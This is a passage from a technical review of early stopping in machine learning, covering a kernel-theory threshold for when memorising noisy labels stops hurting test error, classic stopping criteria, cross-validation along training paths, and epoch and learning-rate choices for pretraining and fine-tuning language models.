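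In further runs, they changed the optimiser, learning rate and batch size. With about 447 parameters per image, the deep networks always ended close to their lowest test error. For one residual network, they also varied the number of images from 1,536 to 9,216 and the share of random labels up to 80%. The final test error varied a lot across these settings, but memorising the random labels never made test error rise substantially late in training.

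A network might be able to memorise automobiles without affecting how it classifies cats and dogs, so they also tried replacing the automobiles with additional cats and dogs that had random labels. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again reached their lowest test error after memorising all the random labels, although with the squared loss some of them then got visibly worse. About half the random labels in this version are correct by chance, so only about 10% of all the labels are wrong.

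### A model with rules and facts

To find out when late deterioration disappears, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová use a model from *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026). The inputs $x$ are random vectors of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the label follows a rule, the sign of $w_\star^\top x$ for a fixed random vector $w_\star$. Otherwise, the label is a random sign, which represents a fact to memorise. Test error is the share of new inputs on which the classifier disagrees with the rule. Since about half the random labels agree with the rule by chance, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ means that about 5% of the labels are wrong.

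The learner uses gradient flow on the squared loss with a kernel of the form $k(x,x') = h(x^\top x'/d)$. In high dimensions, $x^\top x'/d$ is close to zero for two different inputs and equals 1 for an input and itself. The kernel's behaviour therefore depends on $h$ only near 0 and at 1, and for calculating the errors, the matrix of similarities between training inputs simplifies to

$$K \approx \mu_1^2\,\frac{XX^\top}{d} + \mu_\star^2 I, \qquad \mu_1^2 = h'(0), \qquad \mu_\star^2 = h(1)-h(0)-h'(0).$$

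The first term links different examples, so it can carry the rule over to new inputs. The second links each example only to itself. It lets the model fit any label while having almost no direct effect on other predictions, much like the weak features in the regression example. The kernel angle $\gamma$ measures the balance between the two terms:

$$\tan\gamma = \frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star}.$$

A large angle means that the kernel mostly learns the rule, and a small angle means that it mostly stores individual labels.

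### Deriving the threshold

The derivation compares what gradient flow learns in each direction with what it should learn. First, split each label into a part proportional to the score $w_\star^\top x/\sqrt d$ and an uncorrelated remainder. The score has variance 1, and its correlation with the label is

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

The remainder has variance $1-a^2$ and acts as noise. It includes the random labels and the mismatch between a linear score and a label that can only be $+1$ or $-1$.

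Let $\lambda$ be an eigenvalue of $XX^\top/d$. The rule has no preferred direction, so as in the comparison with ridge regression, the ideal filter has the ridge form

$$f^*(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+b_c}, \qquad b_c = \frac{1-a^2}{a^2}.$$

On new inputs, gradient flow from zero has the filter

$$f_t(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+b}\left(1-e^{-\mu_1^2t(\lambda+b)}\right), \qquad b = \frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{1}{\tan^2\gamma}.$$

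Even though the model eventually fits every training label, its predictions on new inputs are those of a linear ridge model with penalty $b$. If $b$ is at least $b_c$, the filter rises towards the ideal in every direction without passing it, but if $b$ is smaller, the filter eventually rises too far. For squared error, stopping early therefore helps only when $b$ is below $b_c$.

Classification error needs one more step, because multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number does not change any predicted class. Only the relative sizes of the filters matter. Late in training, the variance that a direction adds to the predictions, per unit of signal, is proportional to

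$$\frac{\lambda+b_c}{\lambda+b}.$$

If $b < b_c$, this ratio is largest for small $\lambda$. The directions that the model learns last are then the noisiest, and test error eventually rises. If $b > b_c$, the last directions are the cleanest, so test error keeps falling. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that it also falls until convergence when $b = b_c$. The threshold is therefore

$$\tan\gamma_c = \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right]^{-1/2}.$$

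For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the correlation $a$ is 0.718 and $b_c$ is 0.939. This gives $\tan\gamma_c = 1.032$, so $\gamma_c \approx 0.801$ radians, or $0.255\pi$. More random labels lower the threshold to $0.220\pi$ at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $0.131\pi$ at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so more kernels benefit from early stopping.

### The three regimes

The threshold divides the kernels into three groups:

- **Above the threshold**, test error reaches its minimum at a finite time and then rises, so early stopping helps.
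- **Below the threshold**, test error falls until interpolation, but the final model is worse than one with a better kernel.
- **At the threshold**, test error also falls until interpolation, and the final model has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any training time.

The table lists the formulas' results for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 2.2 examples per input dimension. The Gaussian kernel is $h(u) = e^{-\eta(1-u)}$, where a larger $\eta$ makes similarity fall off faster. The ReLU and erf kernels correspond to very wide networks with a fixed random first layer and the corresponding activation function (erf is a smooth S-shaped curve).

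| Kernel | Angle | Test error at interpolation | Test error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\eta = 3$ | $0.130\pi$ | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Gaussian, $\eta = 1.205$ | $0.255\pi$ | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| ReLU | $0.327\pi$ | 21.2% | 20.8% |
| erf | $0.405\pi$ | 22.1% | 20.8% |

The first row shows that a model can perform poorly even if it does not benefit from early stopping. Its kernel puts so much weight on individual labels that the model learns too little of the rule. The ReLU kernel's angle is above the threshold for every $\varepsilon$, so early stopping always helps at least slightly with this kernel.

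Interpolation is the best choice only within this family of kernels. In the same setting, Farné and colleagues calculate that the best method of any kind would have a test error of 20.1%. The kernel models' error grows relative to the best possible error as $n/d$ increases. For fixed $\varepsilon$, their test error shrinks in proportion to $(n/d)^{-1/2}$, whatever the kernel or ridge penalty, while the best possible error shrinks in proportion to $(n/d)^{-1}$.

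### Why overshooting often costs little

The number of examples per dimension, $n/d$, changes the spread of the eigenvalues $\lambda$ but not the threshold, because whether the last directions are the noisiest depends only on whether $b$ is smaller than $b_c$.

The spread of the positive eigenvalues affects how much harm extra training does. If they were all equal, training from zero for longer would only rescale the predictions, without changing any predicted class. They are nearly equal, relative to their size, when $n$ is either much smaller or much larger than $d$, so training too long does little harm in either case.

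Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot the benefit of early stopping for a kernel with $\gamma = \pi/5$. There is none until more than about 26% of the labels are random. Beyond that point, the contours mark benefits of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. The benefit can be larger for kernels further above the threshold. In the table, regularising the erf kernel lowers its test error by 1.3 points, and early stopping from a zero start should achieve nearly all of that reduction.

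Above the threshold, the kernel's built-in penalty $b$ is too small, and an explicit ridge penalty of $b_c-b$ (in units of $\mu_1^2$) makes up the difference. For the ReLU kernel, this is $0.939-0.363 = 0.576$. The ridge model then has the ideal filter in every direction. Early stopping, as in linear regression, cannot match that filter for every $\lambda$ at once. The gap between early stopping and ridge is almost invisible in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's plot when training starts from zero, but it is larger when training starts from random coefficients. Below the threshold, the built-in penalty is already too large, so any additional penalty or early stopping makes the model worse.

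### Comparison with theories that favour stopping

This result is consistent with the theories in which early stopping has large benefits, because they describe different problems. In the rules-and-facts model, the rule has no preferred direction, so early stopping cannot separate a few strong signal directions from many weak noise directions. That separation produced its largest advantages in linear regression. Early stopping can still shrink the predictions, but this does not change the predicted classes.

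Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show that the same threshold holds when the inputs vary more in some directions than others, as long as the rule is independent of those directions. The threshold may change if the rule lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most. In Wu and colleagues' lower bound for logistic regression, the signal lies in relatively few directions, and interpolating classifiers need exponentially many examples.

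Whether training to zero error is best also depends on the loss. Farné and colleagues also analyse the hinge loss, which penalises an example only if its margin is below 1. Within this kernel family, the hinge loss reaches its lowest test error with a positive penalty, so the best model no longer memorises all the random labels. In the setting of the table, the ReLU kernel with a tuned hinge loss has a test error of 20.3%, lower than that of any model trained with the squared loss.

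The image experiments measure only whether the predicted class is correct. In the cross-entropy runs, the training loss kept falling after the networks had fit every random label, so their margins were still growing. Their probabilities may therefore have become overconfident while their test error stayed flat, as in the grower's classification example. Someone who needs reliable probabilities could still have reason to stop early or recalibrate the model.

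Theories of two-layer networks that learn features predict that label noise does harm late in training, including by causing the networks to unlearn features. The two-layer network in the CIFAR-10 experiment deteriorated late in training, which is consistent with these theories. The evidence on deeper networks is mixed. Li and colleagues' four-layer network got worse on MNIST after fitting corrupted labels, even though it had nearly 100 weights per image. In Stephenson and Lee's experiments with ten CIFAR-10 classes and 10% wrong labels, ResNet18's test error was lower at its first minimum than at the end of training. These studies differ from Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's in the number of classes, the kind of label noise and the training procedure, and no experiment has isolated which difference matters. The claim that large, deep networks do not need early stopping is therefore best supported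 for two-class image problems like the one Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested.

### What the kernel theory leaves unexplained

The test-error curves of the deep networks resemble those of a kernel at the threshold, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not show that the networks learn features with the same geometry, or explain how training, depth or architecture would produce that geometry. Their theory uses a fixed kernel, whereas the networks' features change during training.

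The resemblance is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If a kernel above the threshold starts from large random coefficients, it can memorise all the random labels before it has finished learning the rule. In that case, its test error reaches a minimum after memorisation and then rises only slightly. A network whose test error is lowest after memorisation could likewise benefit slightly from early stopping, but the benefit would be hard to see among the fluctuations.

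Farné and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the features. They trained networks on 6,144 images of cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles, froze every layer except the last, and refitted the last layer with different ridge penalties. With random features, the model with the lowest test error got many of the automobiles' labels wrong. Features from a trained two-layer network reduced this conflict between low test error and fitting the random labels, but did not remove it. With features from a four-layer network, the model with the lowest test error still gave every automobile its assigned label. Training had therefore produced features that let one linear layer both apply the rule for cats and dogs and fit the random automobile labels. The experiment does not show whether the extra depth was the reason.

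## Choosing the stopping time in practice

Most people choose a stopping time with held-out data. Other methods reuse the training data, look for signs of memorisation or scale up the stopping time of a smaller run.

### The patience rule

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside a validation set, which the model never trains on.
2. Measure the error on it at regular intervals, such as after every epoch.
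3. Save the weights whenever this validation error reaches a new low.
4. Stop after a fixed number of measurements without a new low, and return the saved weights.

The fixed number in step 4 is called the patience. A patience of 10 adds ten intervals of training after the best checkpoint, but it lets the run continue through shorter rises in validation error.

Rules of this kind go back to Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, who compared 14 stopping criteria from three families. Let $E(t)$ be the validation error after epoch $t$ and $E_{\min}(t)$ the lowest value so far. The generalisation loss is the percentage by which the current error exceeds that minimum:

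$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E(t)}{E_{\min}(t)}-1\right).$$

- **$GL_\alpha$** stops when the generalisation loss exceeds $\alpha$.
- **$PQ_\alpha$** stops when the generalisation loss divided by recent training progress exceeds $\alpha$. Progress is the amount, in tenths of a percent, by which the average training error over the last five epochs exceeds the lowest of the five.
- **$UP_s$** stops when validation error, measured every five epochs, has risen $s$ times in a row.

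Suppose the lowest validation error so far is 0.200 and the current one is 0.206. The generalisation loss is 3, so $GL_2$ stops training and $GL_5$ continues. If the average training error is 2% above its recent minimum, progress is 20 and the quotient of generalisation loss to progress is 0.15, so $PQ_1$ continues. If progress falls to 2 while the generalisation loss stays at 3, the quotient rises to 1.5 and $PQ_1$ stops training.

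$UP_s$ is the closest to a patience rule, but its count restarts whenever the error falls from one measurement to the next, whereas a patience count restarts only when the error reaches a new overall low.

Prechelt's *Early Stopping* reports results from 1,296 training runs on 12 small datasets. The table compares six of the 14 stopping criteria, with training time and test error relative to $GL_2$. The last column is the share of runs in which a criterion reached the lowest validation error of all 14.

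| Criterion | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $UP_2$ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| $GL_2$ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| $UP_4$ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| $GL_5$ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| $PQ_3$ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| $UP_8$ | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Using $UP_8$ instead of $UP_2$ made training take about four times as long and lowered test error by 3.5%. Prechelt therefore recommended fast stopping criteria unless small improvements justify much longer training.

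One validation curve in the same work had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began around epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 took about seven times as long as training until just after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, and lowered validation error by only 1.1%.

These ratios may not apply to modern networks. The datasets had between 214 and 7,200 examples, and no layer had more than 32 hidden units. No run exceeded 3,000 epochs, so the experiment could not detect a second descent after that point.

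To avoid losing the held-out examples, Prechelt suggested finding a stopping time and then retraining from scratch on all the data. However, the best stopping time can change with the number of examples $n$. If it grows as $n^{2/3}$, as in one of the kernel problems, 50% more data makes it 31% longer.

In 1995, Amari, Murata and colleagues analysed how much data to hold out. They also found that early stopping brings only a small gain in the asymptotic case, when there is plenty of data for the size of the network, even if the learner knows the optimal stopping time.

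### Validation noise and the choice of metric

The grower's classification problem shows how a small validation set affects the choice of stopping time. As before, the model's weight satisfies $w + e^w = t+1$, the model classifies 80% of plots correctly, and its logistic risk is lowest at $t = 4.4$.

Suppose the model predicts the correct class for a share $q$ of the validation plots. The validation loss is

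$$q\ln(1+e^{-w}) + (1-q)\ln(1+e^{w}),$$

which is lowest at $w = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The grower therefore selects the time

$$t = \frac{q}{1-q} + \ln\frac{q}{1-q} - 1.$$

On average $q$ is 0.8, but with $m$ validation plots it has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.16/m}$. The table shows the result when $q$ is one standard deviation below or above its average.

| Validation plots | Correct predictions | Selected time | Excess logistic risk |
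|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 (72%) | 2.5 | 0.017 |
| 25 | 22 (88%) | 8.3 | 0.026 |
| 400 | 312 (78%) | 3.8 | 0.001 |
| 400 | 328 (82%) | 5.1 | 0.001 |

With 25 plots, a difference of four correct predictions more than triples the selected stopping time. More patience would not help, because the validation curve is smooth in every case and its minimum is in the wrong place.

If the grower monitors accuracy instead, the validation score is the same at every time after training starts, so the patience rule returns the first checkpoint. If that checkpoint is at $t = 0.5$, the model gives seed A a 56% chance of success. It predicts the best possible classes, but its probabilities are far too cautious. A rule that kept the latest of the tied checkpoints would have the opposite problem, because the model becomes increasingly overconfident as training continues.

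Repeated checking makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is, since a low validation error is partly luck. Similarly, *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) points out that a high-probability bound for a fixed time generally does not hold at a time chosen after repeated looks at the run. For example, if separate bounds for 20 checkpoints each hold with probability 95% and their failures are independent, all 20 hold with probability only 36%. Bounds that each hold with probability 99.75% would guarantee 95% overall, but they would be wider.

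### Cross-validation along the training path

In $K$-fold cross-validation, the learner splits the data into $K$ parts, trains $K$ models that each leave out a different part, and averages their errors on the parts they left out. This avoids setting aside one fixed validation set.

Cross-validation trains each model on less data than the final model will have, which matters when the numbers of examples and features are similar. With 1,000 examples and 800 features, five-fold cross-validation trains each model on 800 examples. In Advani and Saxe's model, overtraining does the most damage when the numbers of examples and features are equal, so cross-validation would greatly exaggerate the danger of training the final model for too long.

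Leaving out one example at a time nearly removes this bias but requires $n$ training runs. Generalised cross-validation is a cheap approximation that needs only one. It divides the training error by a correction for how closely the model can fit its labels. For gradient flow on the squared loss, the estimate is

$$\text{GCV}(t) = \frac{\text{training error at } t}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i t}\right)^2}.$$

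This approximation works for ridge regression, but Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, prove that it is inconsistent for gradient descent at almost every training time, meaning that it does not approach the true risk as the numbers of examples and features grow together. The result holds even when the true function is linear and the features are independent Gaussians. In their simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, the estimate was far from the true risk, while leave-one-out cross-validation stayed accurate.

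Labels that are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$ show why the estimate fails. The expected training error is then $\sigma^2$ times the average of $e^{-2\lambda_i t}$, so

$$\text{GCV}(t) \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{\frac1n\sum_i e^{-2\lambda_i t}}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i t}\right)^2}.$$

Late in training, only the slowest directions contribute noticeably to either sum. If they make up 1% of all directions, the ratio approaches 100, whatever the true risk is. Ridge regression avoids this because the unfitted part of each direction is $\alpha/(\lambda_i+\alpha)$. As the penalty $\alpha$ shrinks, these parts all fall in proportion to $\alpha$, so no small group of directions comes to dominate the sums.

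Patil and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out cross-validation estimate approaches the true risk at all times on the training path simultaneously. The model it selects therefore has asymptotically the same risk as the model at the oracle stopping time. The theorem allows the true function to be nonlinear, but it requires the total training time to stay bounded as the data grow, so it does not cover training to convergence.

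They also show how to avoid the $n$ separate runs. In ridge regression, one can put the left-out example back with the model's own prediction as its label. The example then has zero error and does not change the fit, which gives a simple formula for the left-out prediction. Under gradient descent, that prediction changes at every step, so the substitute label must change too. The resulting exact formula takes on the order of $n^3+n^2k+nk^2$ operations for $k$ steps, compared with $n^3k$ for separate runs. With a thousand examples and a thousand steps, that is about 300 times fewer. It still requires a full eigenvalue decomposition, which takes more computation than solving the regression problem directly.

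*Estimating Generalization Performance Along the Trajectory of Proximal SGD in Robust Regression* (Tan and Bellec, 2024) extends error estimates along the training path to stochastic gradient descent and to losses that limit the influence of outliers. The method uses a single training run and corrects the current residuals with a weighted sum of terms from earlier steps. It estimates the error up to a constant that is the same at every step, which is enough to find the step with the lowest error. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and batches that contain at least a fixed fraction of the data, but neural-network training usually meets neither condition.

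### Stopping without held-out data

The discrepancy principle and the rule of Raskutti and colleagues are earlier stopping rules for regression that need no validation set but require the noise level to be known. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) instead bases the stopping decision on statistics of the gradients that training already computes. Its experiments cover least-squares regression, logistic regression and neural networks.

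Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, calculate a stopping time before training starts. Their model predicts $a^\top h$ from a list of $m$ fixed features $h$. The rule needs the features and labels of the $n$ training examples and a bound $C$ on the length of $h$. It looks for the first minimum of

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |a(t)^\top h_i-y_i| + \frac{2C\|a(t)\|}{\sqrt n}.$$

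The first term is the average absolute training error, which generally falls during training. The second bounds how much worse the model could do on new data, and it rises as the weights grow. Together with a constant, the two terms give an upper bound on test error. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the matrix with entries $h_i^\top h_j$. These give the training residuals at any time without running gradient descent.
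2. Separate the few large eigenvalues from the rest.
3. Find the first time at which the improvement from the large-eigenvalue directions no longer outweighs the other terms in the bound's rate of change.

The search covers only an initial period in which certain terms keep the same sign, so the answer can be slightly early.

In one test, Hoang and colleagues used 10,000 images of handwritten 3s and 5s. They pretrained a small network, froze its hidden layers and applied the rule to its ten final features. The rule chose step 342, while test error was lowest at step 356. This is weak evidence that the rule is precise, because test error was 0.1166 at both steps and only 0.1172 at convergence.

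In another test, with heavy-tailed inputs in 256 dimensions, the rule gave step 45 with 16,384 examples, where the best step was 46. With 512 examples, it gave step 0. The rule doesn't work for overparameterised models because, when there are more parameters than examples, the bound rises almost from the start and the rule allows hardly any training.

Yuan's 2026 thesis, *Robust and Efficient Training of Deep Neural Networks via Principled Stopping Strategies*, presents a method for choosing when to stop if some training labels are wrong. The method uses the model's prediction for each training example after every epoch. An example counts as forgotten if the model's prediction matched its label earlier but no longer does. Yuan finds that the overall pattern of forgetting changes distinctively when a network starts to fit many mislabelled examples, and uses this change to choose the stopping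 time. The thesis also applies the idea to single examples, by reducing further training on those the model has already learned well.

A signal of this kind marks when memorisation starts. Stopping training at that point would have been too early for the larger, deeper networks that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová studied.

### Scaling up a memorisation time

For diffusion models, a small pilot run can help predict when a larger run will start to copy its training images. Suppose a model trained on 2,000 images produces good samples by step 40,000 and its first copies at step 60,000. If memorisation time is proportional to the number of images, a run with 50,000 images should start copying at about 1.5 million steps, or 30 steps per image.

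A second pilot can test the proportionality. With 4,000 images, copies should appear at about 120,000 steps. If they appear at 102,000 instead, the implied exponent is

$$b = \frac{\ln(102{,}000/60{,}000)}{\ln(4{,}000/2{,}000)} \approx 0.77,$$

which is also what Wang and colleagues' two Muon runs suggest. The forecast for 50,000 images is then $60{,}000\times25^{0.77}$, or about 710,000 steps. Stopping at half of the original forecast, 750,000 steps, would already be too late. A forecast this far beyond the pilots therefore needs a wide safety margin, as well as checks for copies during the large run. If sample quality has levelled off long before the forecast, there is little reason to train up to it.

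Several things must stay the same between the pilots and the large run:

- **The network.** Wider networks start copying sooner.
- **The optimiser and learning rate.** Favero and colleagues used Adam, a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 128 for every size of their CIFAR-10 training set.
- **The noise levels.** In kernel models, memorisation takes longer at lower noise.
- **The data.** The images should have the same resolution and come from the same source, with a similar share of duplicates.
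- **The definition of memorisation.** A time based on copies is not comparable with one based on the gap between training and validation loss.

Batch size should also stay fixed, because the evidence on its effect is mixed. With batches of 128, training for 60,000 steps on 2,000 images or 1.5 million steps on 50,000 images makes 3,840 passes through the data. Someone who stopped after that many passes but quadrupled the batch size would train on the 50,000 images for 375,000 steps. That would be far earlier than necessary if batch size barely affects the number of steps before memorisation, as Favero and colleagues found.

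### Stopping a run whose learning rate is falling

Many training runs reduce the learning rate according to a schedule fixed in advance. Under a cosine schedule with $T$ steps and peak rate $\eta_0$, the rate at step $k$ is

$$\eta_k = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{T}\right).$$

If a 10,000-step run stops halfway, its learning rate is still half its peak, whereas a complete 5,000-step schedule would have brought it close to zero. The step sizes sum to about $4{,}090\,\eta_0$ for the halted run and $2{,}500\,\eta_0$ for the complete one, so the halted run has had 64% more training time in the sense of gradient flow, although both take 5,000 steps.

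The halted run also ends with noisier weights. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, stochastic gradients with noise variance $s^2$ make a weight fluctuate with variance of about $\eta s^2/(2\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Lowering $\eta$ to nearly zero removes most of this fluctuation. Validation loss can therefore level off while $\eta$ is high and then fall as $\eta$ drops, so a patience rule may end the run just before that improvement.

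One can compare training lengths fairly by running a complete learning-rate schedule for each. It takes less compute to keep the learning rate constant for most of one long run and start a short decay from each of several saved checkpoints.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared constant and cosine learning-rate schedules for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter language model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. At the paper's recommended learning rate, the cosine schedule gave a lower validation loss in all six comparisons, by 0.045 on average. At a tenth of that rate, the constant schedule gave a lower loss in all six, by 0.018 on average, presumably because the cosine schedule, which decays the learning rate, had trained the model too little.

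The learning-rate schedule can affect other abilities too. In a single pair of eight-epoch runs, validation loss was similar with a constant rate (0.13) and a decaying one (0.14), but the constant-rate model scored 0.15 on IFEval, a test of general instruction-following, while the decaying-rate model scored 0.39.

### Pretraining language models

When a language model is trained on each text only once, the loss on each batch before the update is an estimate of test loss, and the model has little opportunity to memorise examples through repetition. The computing budget usually determines when training ends.

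Repeating the data brings overfitting back. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens (words or parts of words). For a model with 300 million parameters, more epochs lowered validation loss at first and then raised it.

They first kept weight decay at its standard value of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. This is similar to early stopping, except that every run completes its schedule. Even with this tuning, the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, had a higher loss than the one with 600 million.

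When they also tuned weight decay, loss fell with each increase in model size. The best settings were:

| Parameters | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

Stronger weight decay therefore had a benefit that choosing the number of epochs could not provide. But training length still mattered, since changing the number of epochs from these values did not improve the models. In the linear theory of Stark and Steinberger, by contrast, stopping early has no benefit once the best penalty is used.

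The best training length also depends on how people will use the model. Kim and colleagues got the best results from combining several models' predictions when they trained each model for more epochs, and with less weight decay, than would be best for a model used alone. For an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, this lowered the estimated loss from 3.34 to 3.27. Task performance improved as validation loss fell in these experiments. Averaged across three standard benchmarks, the best combination of models scored 9% higher than the best model without the stronger regularisation.

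Strong weight decay does not always help. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares values of 0.1 and 1.0. In a single pass, the stronger setting gave a higher loss at every compute budget. With 250 million unique tokens and repetition allowed, it did better above about $3.2\times10^{18}$ operations, roughly the compute needed to train a 300-million-parameter model for seven epochs. It also allowed training for more epochs before overfitting.

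*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that batch size substantially affects the lowest loss that repeated training can reach. Applying weight decay to the model's word representations and regrouping the texts in each epoch also helped. The best settings can need so many consecutive steps that training reaches its deadline before the model overfits. The experiments used dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token, so the conclusions may not hold for other designs.

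### How many epochs of fine-tuning

O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. They trained for one, two, four or eight epochs, with a complete schedule for each length. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every case. By eight epochs it had risen 40% to 120% on the harder tasks.

The models' scores on the tasks, mostly graded by another language model, held steady or rose through eight epochs, so stopping at the lowest validation loss could have missed a slightly better model for the task. However, extra training reduced general instruction-following in about half the cases. In one, the IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

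One reason for caution is that the task scores are not independent of the training data, since the training examples had been revised until they passed the same kind of grading. The scores still show that validation loss can be a good guide to one choice and a poor guide to another. When O'Neill and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size in one-epoch runs, models with lower validation loss generally did better on the tasks.

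More data barely changed the best number of epochs. With 10,000 or 15,000 examples, four epochs always gave a higher validation loss than the better of one or two epochs. Replacing a second pass through 5,000 examples with 5,000 new ones, or making the equivalent change in longer runs, lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a study of code generation, validation loss was a better guide to how many epochs to train for. On the HumanEval+ programming benchmark, the loss was 0.409 after one epoch, 0.389 after two and 0.444 after three. The epoch with the lowest loss was also among the best for task performance. On a second benchmark, MBPP+, models trained for one or two epochs solved 88.4% of problems within 100 attempts, compared with 87.2% after three epochs. Increasing the HumanEval+ validation set from 16 to 49 problems did not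 change the selected epoch.

Repetition can be much more useful when the training examples contain long written-out reasoning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) holds the number of weight updates fixed and compares many epochs on a few examples with fewer epochs on more examples. Both models tested did better on difficult reasoning benchmarks when trained for more epochs on the smaller set. This need not contradict O'Neill and colleagues' result on new data, which concerns validation loss on other kinds of task.

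Long fine-tuning can also harm performance outside the target task or at a later stage of training. *EvoLM* (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples for 1 to 32 epochs. Performance on problems like the training examples kept improving, but by less and less, while performance on other kinds of problem sometimes fell. Models fine-tuned for too long also gained less from later reinforcement learning.
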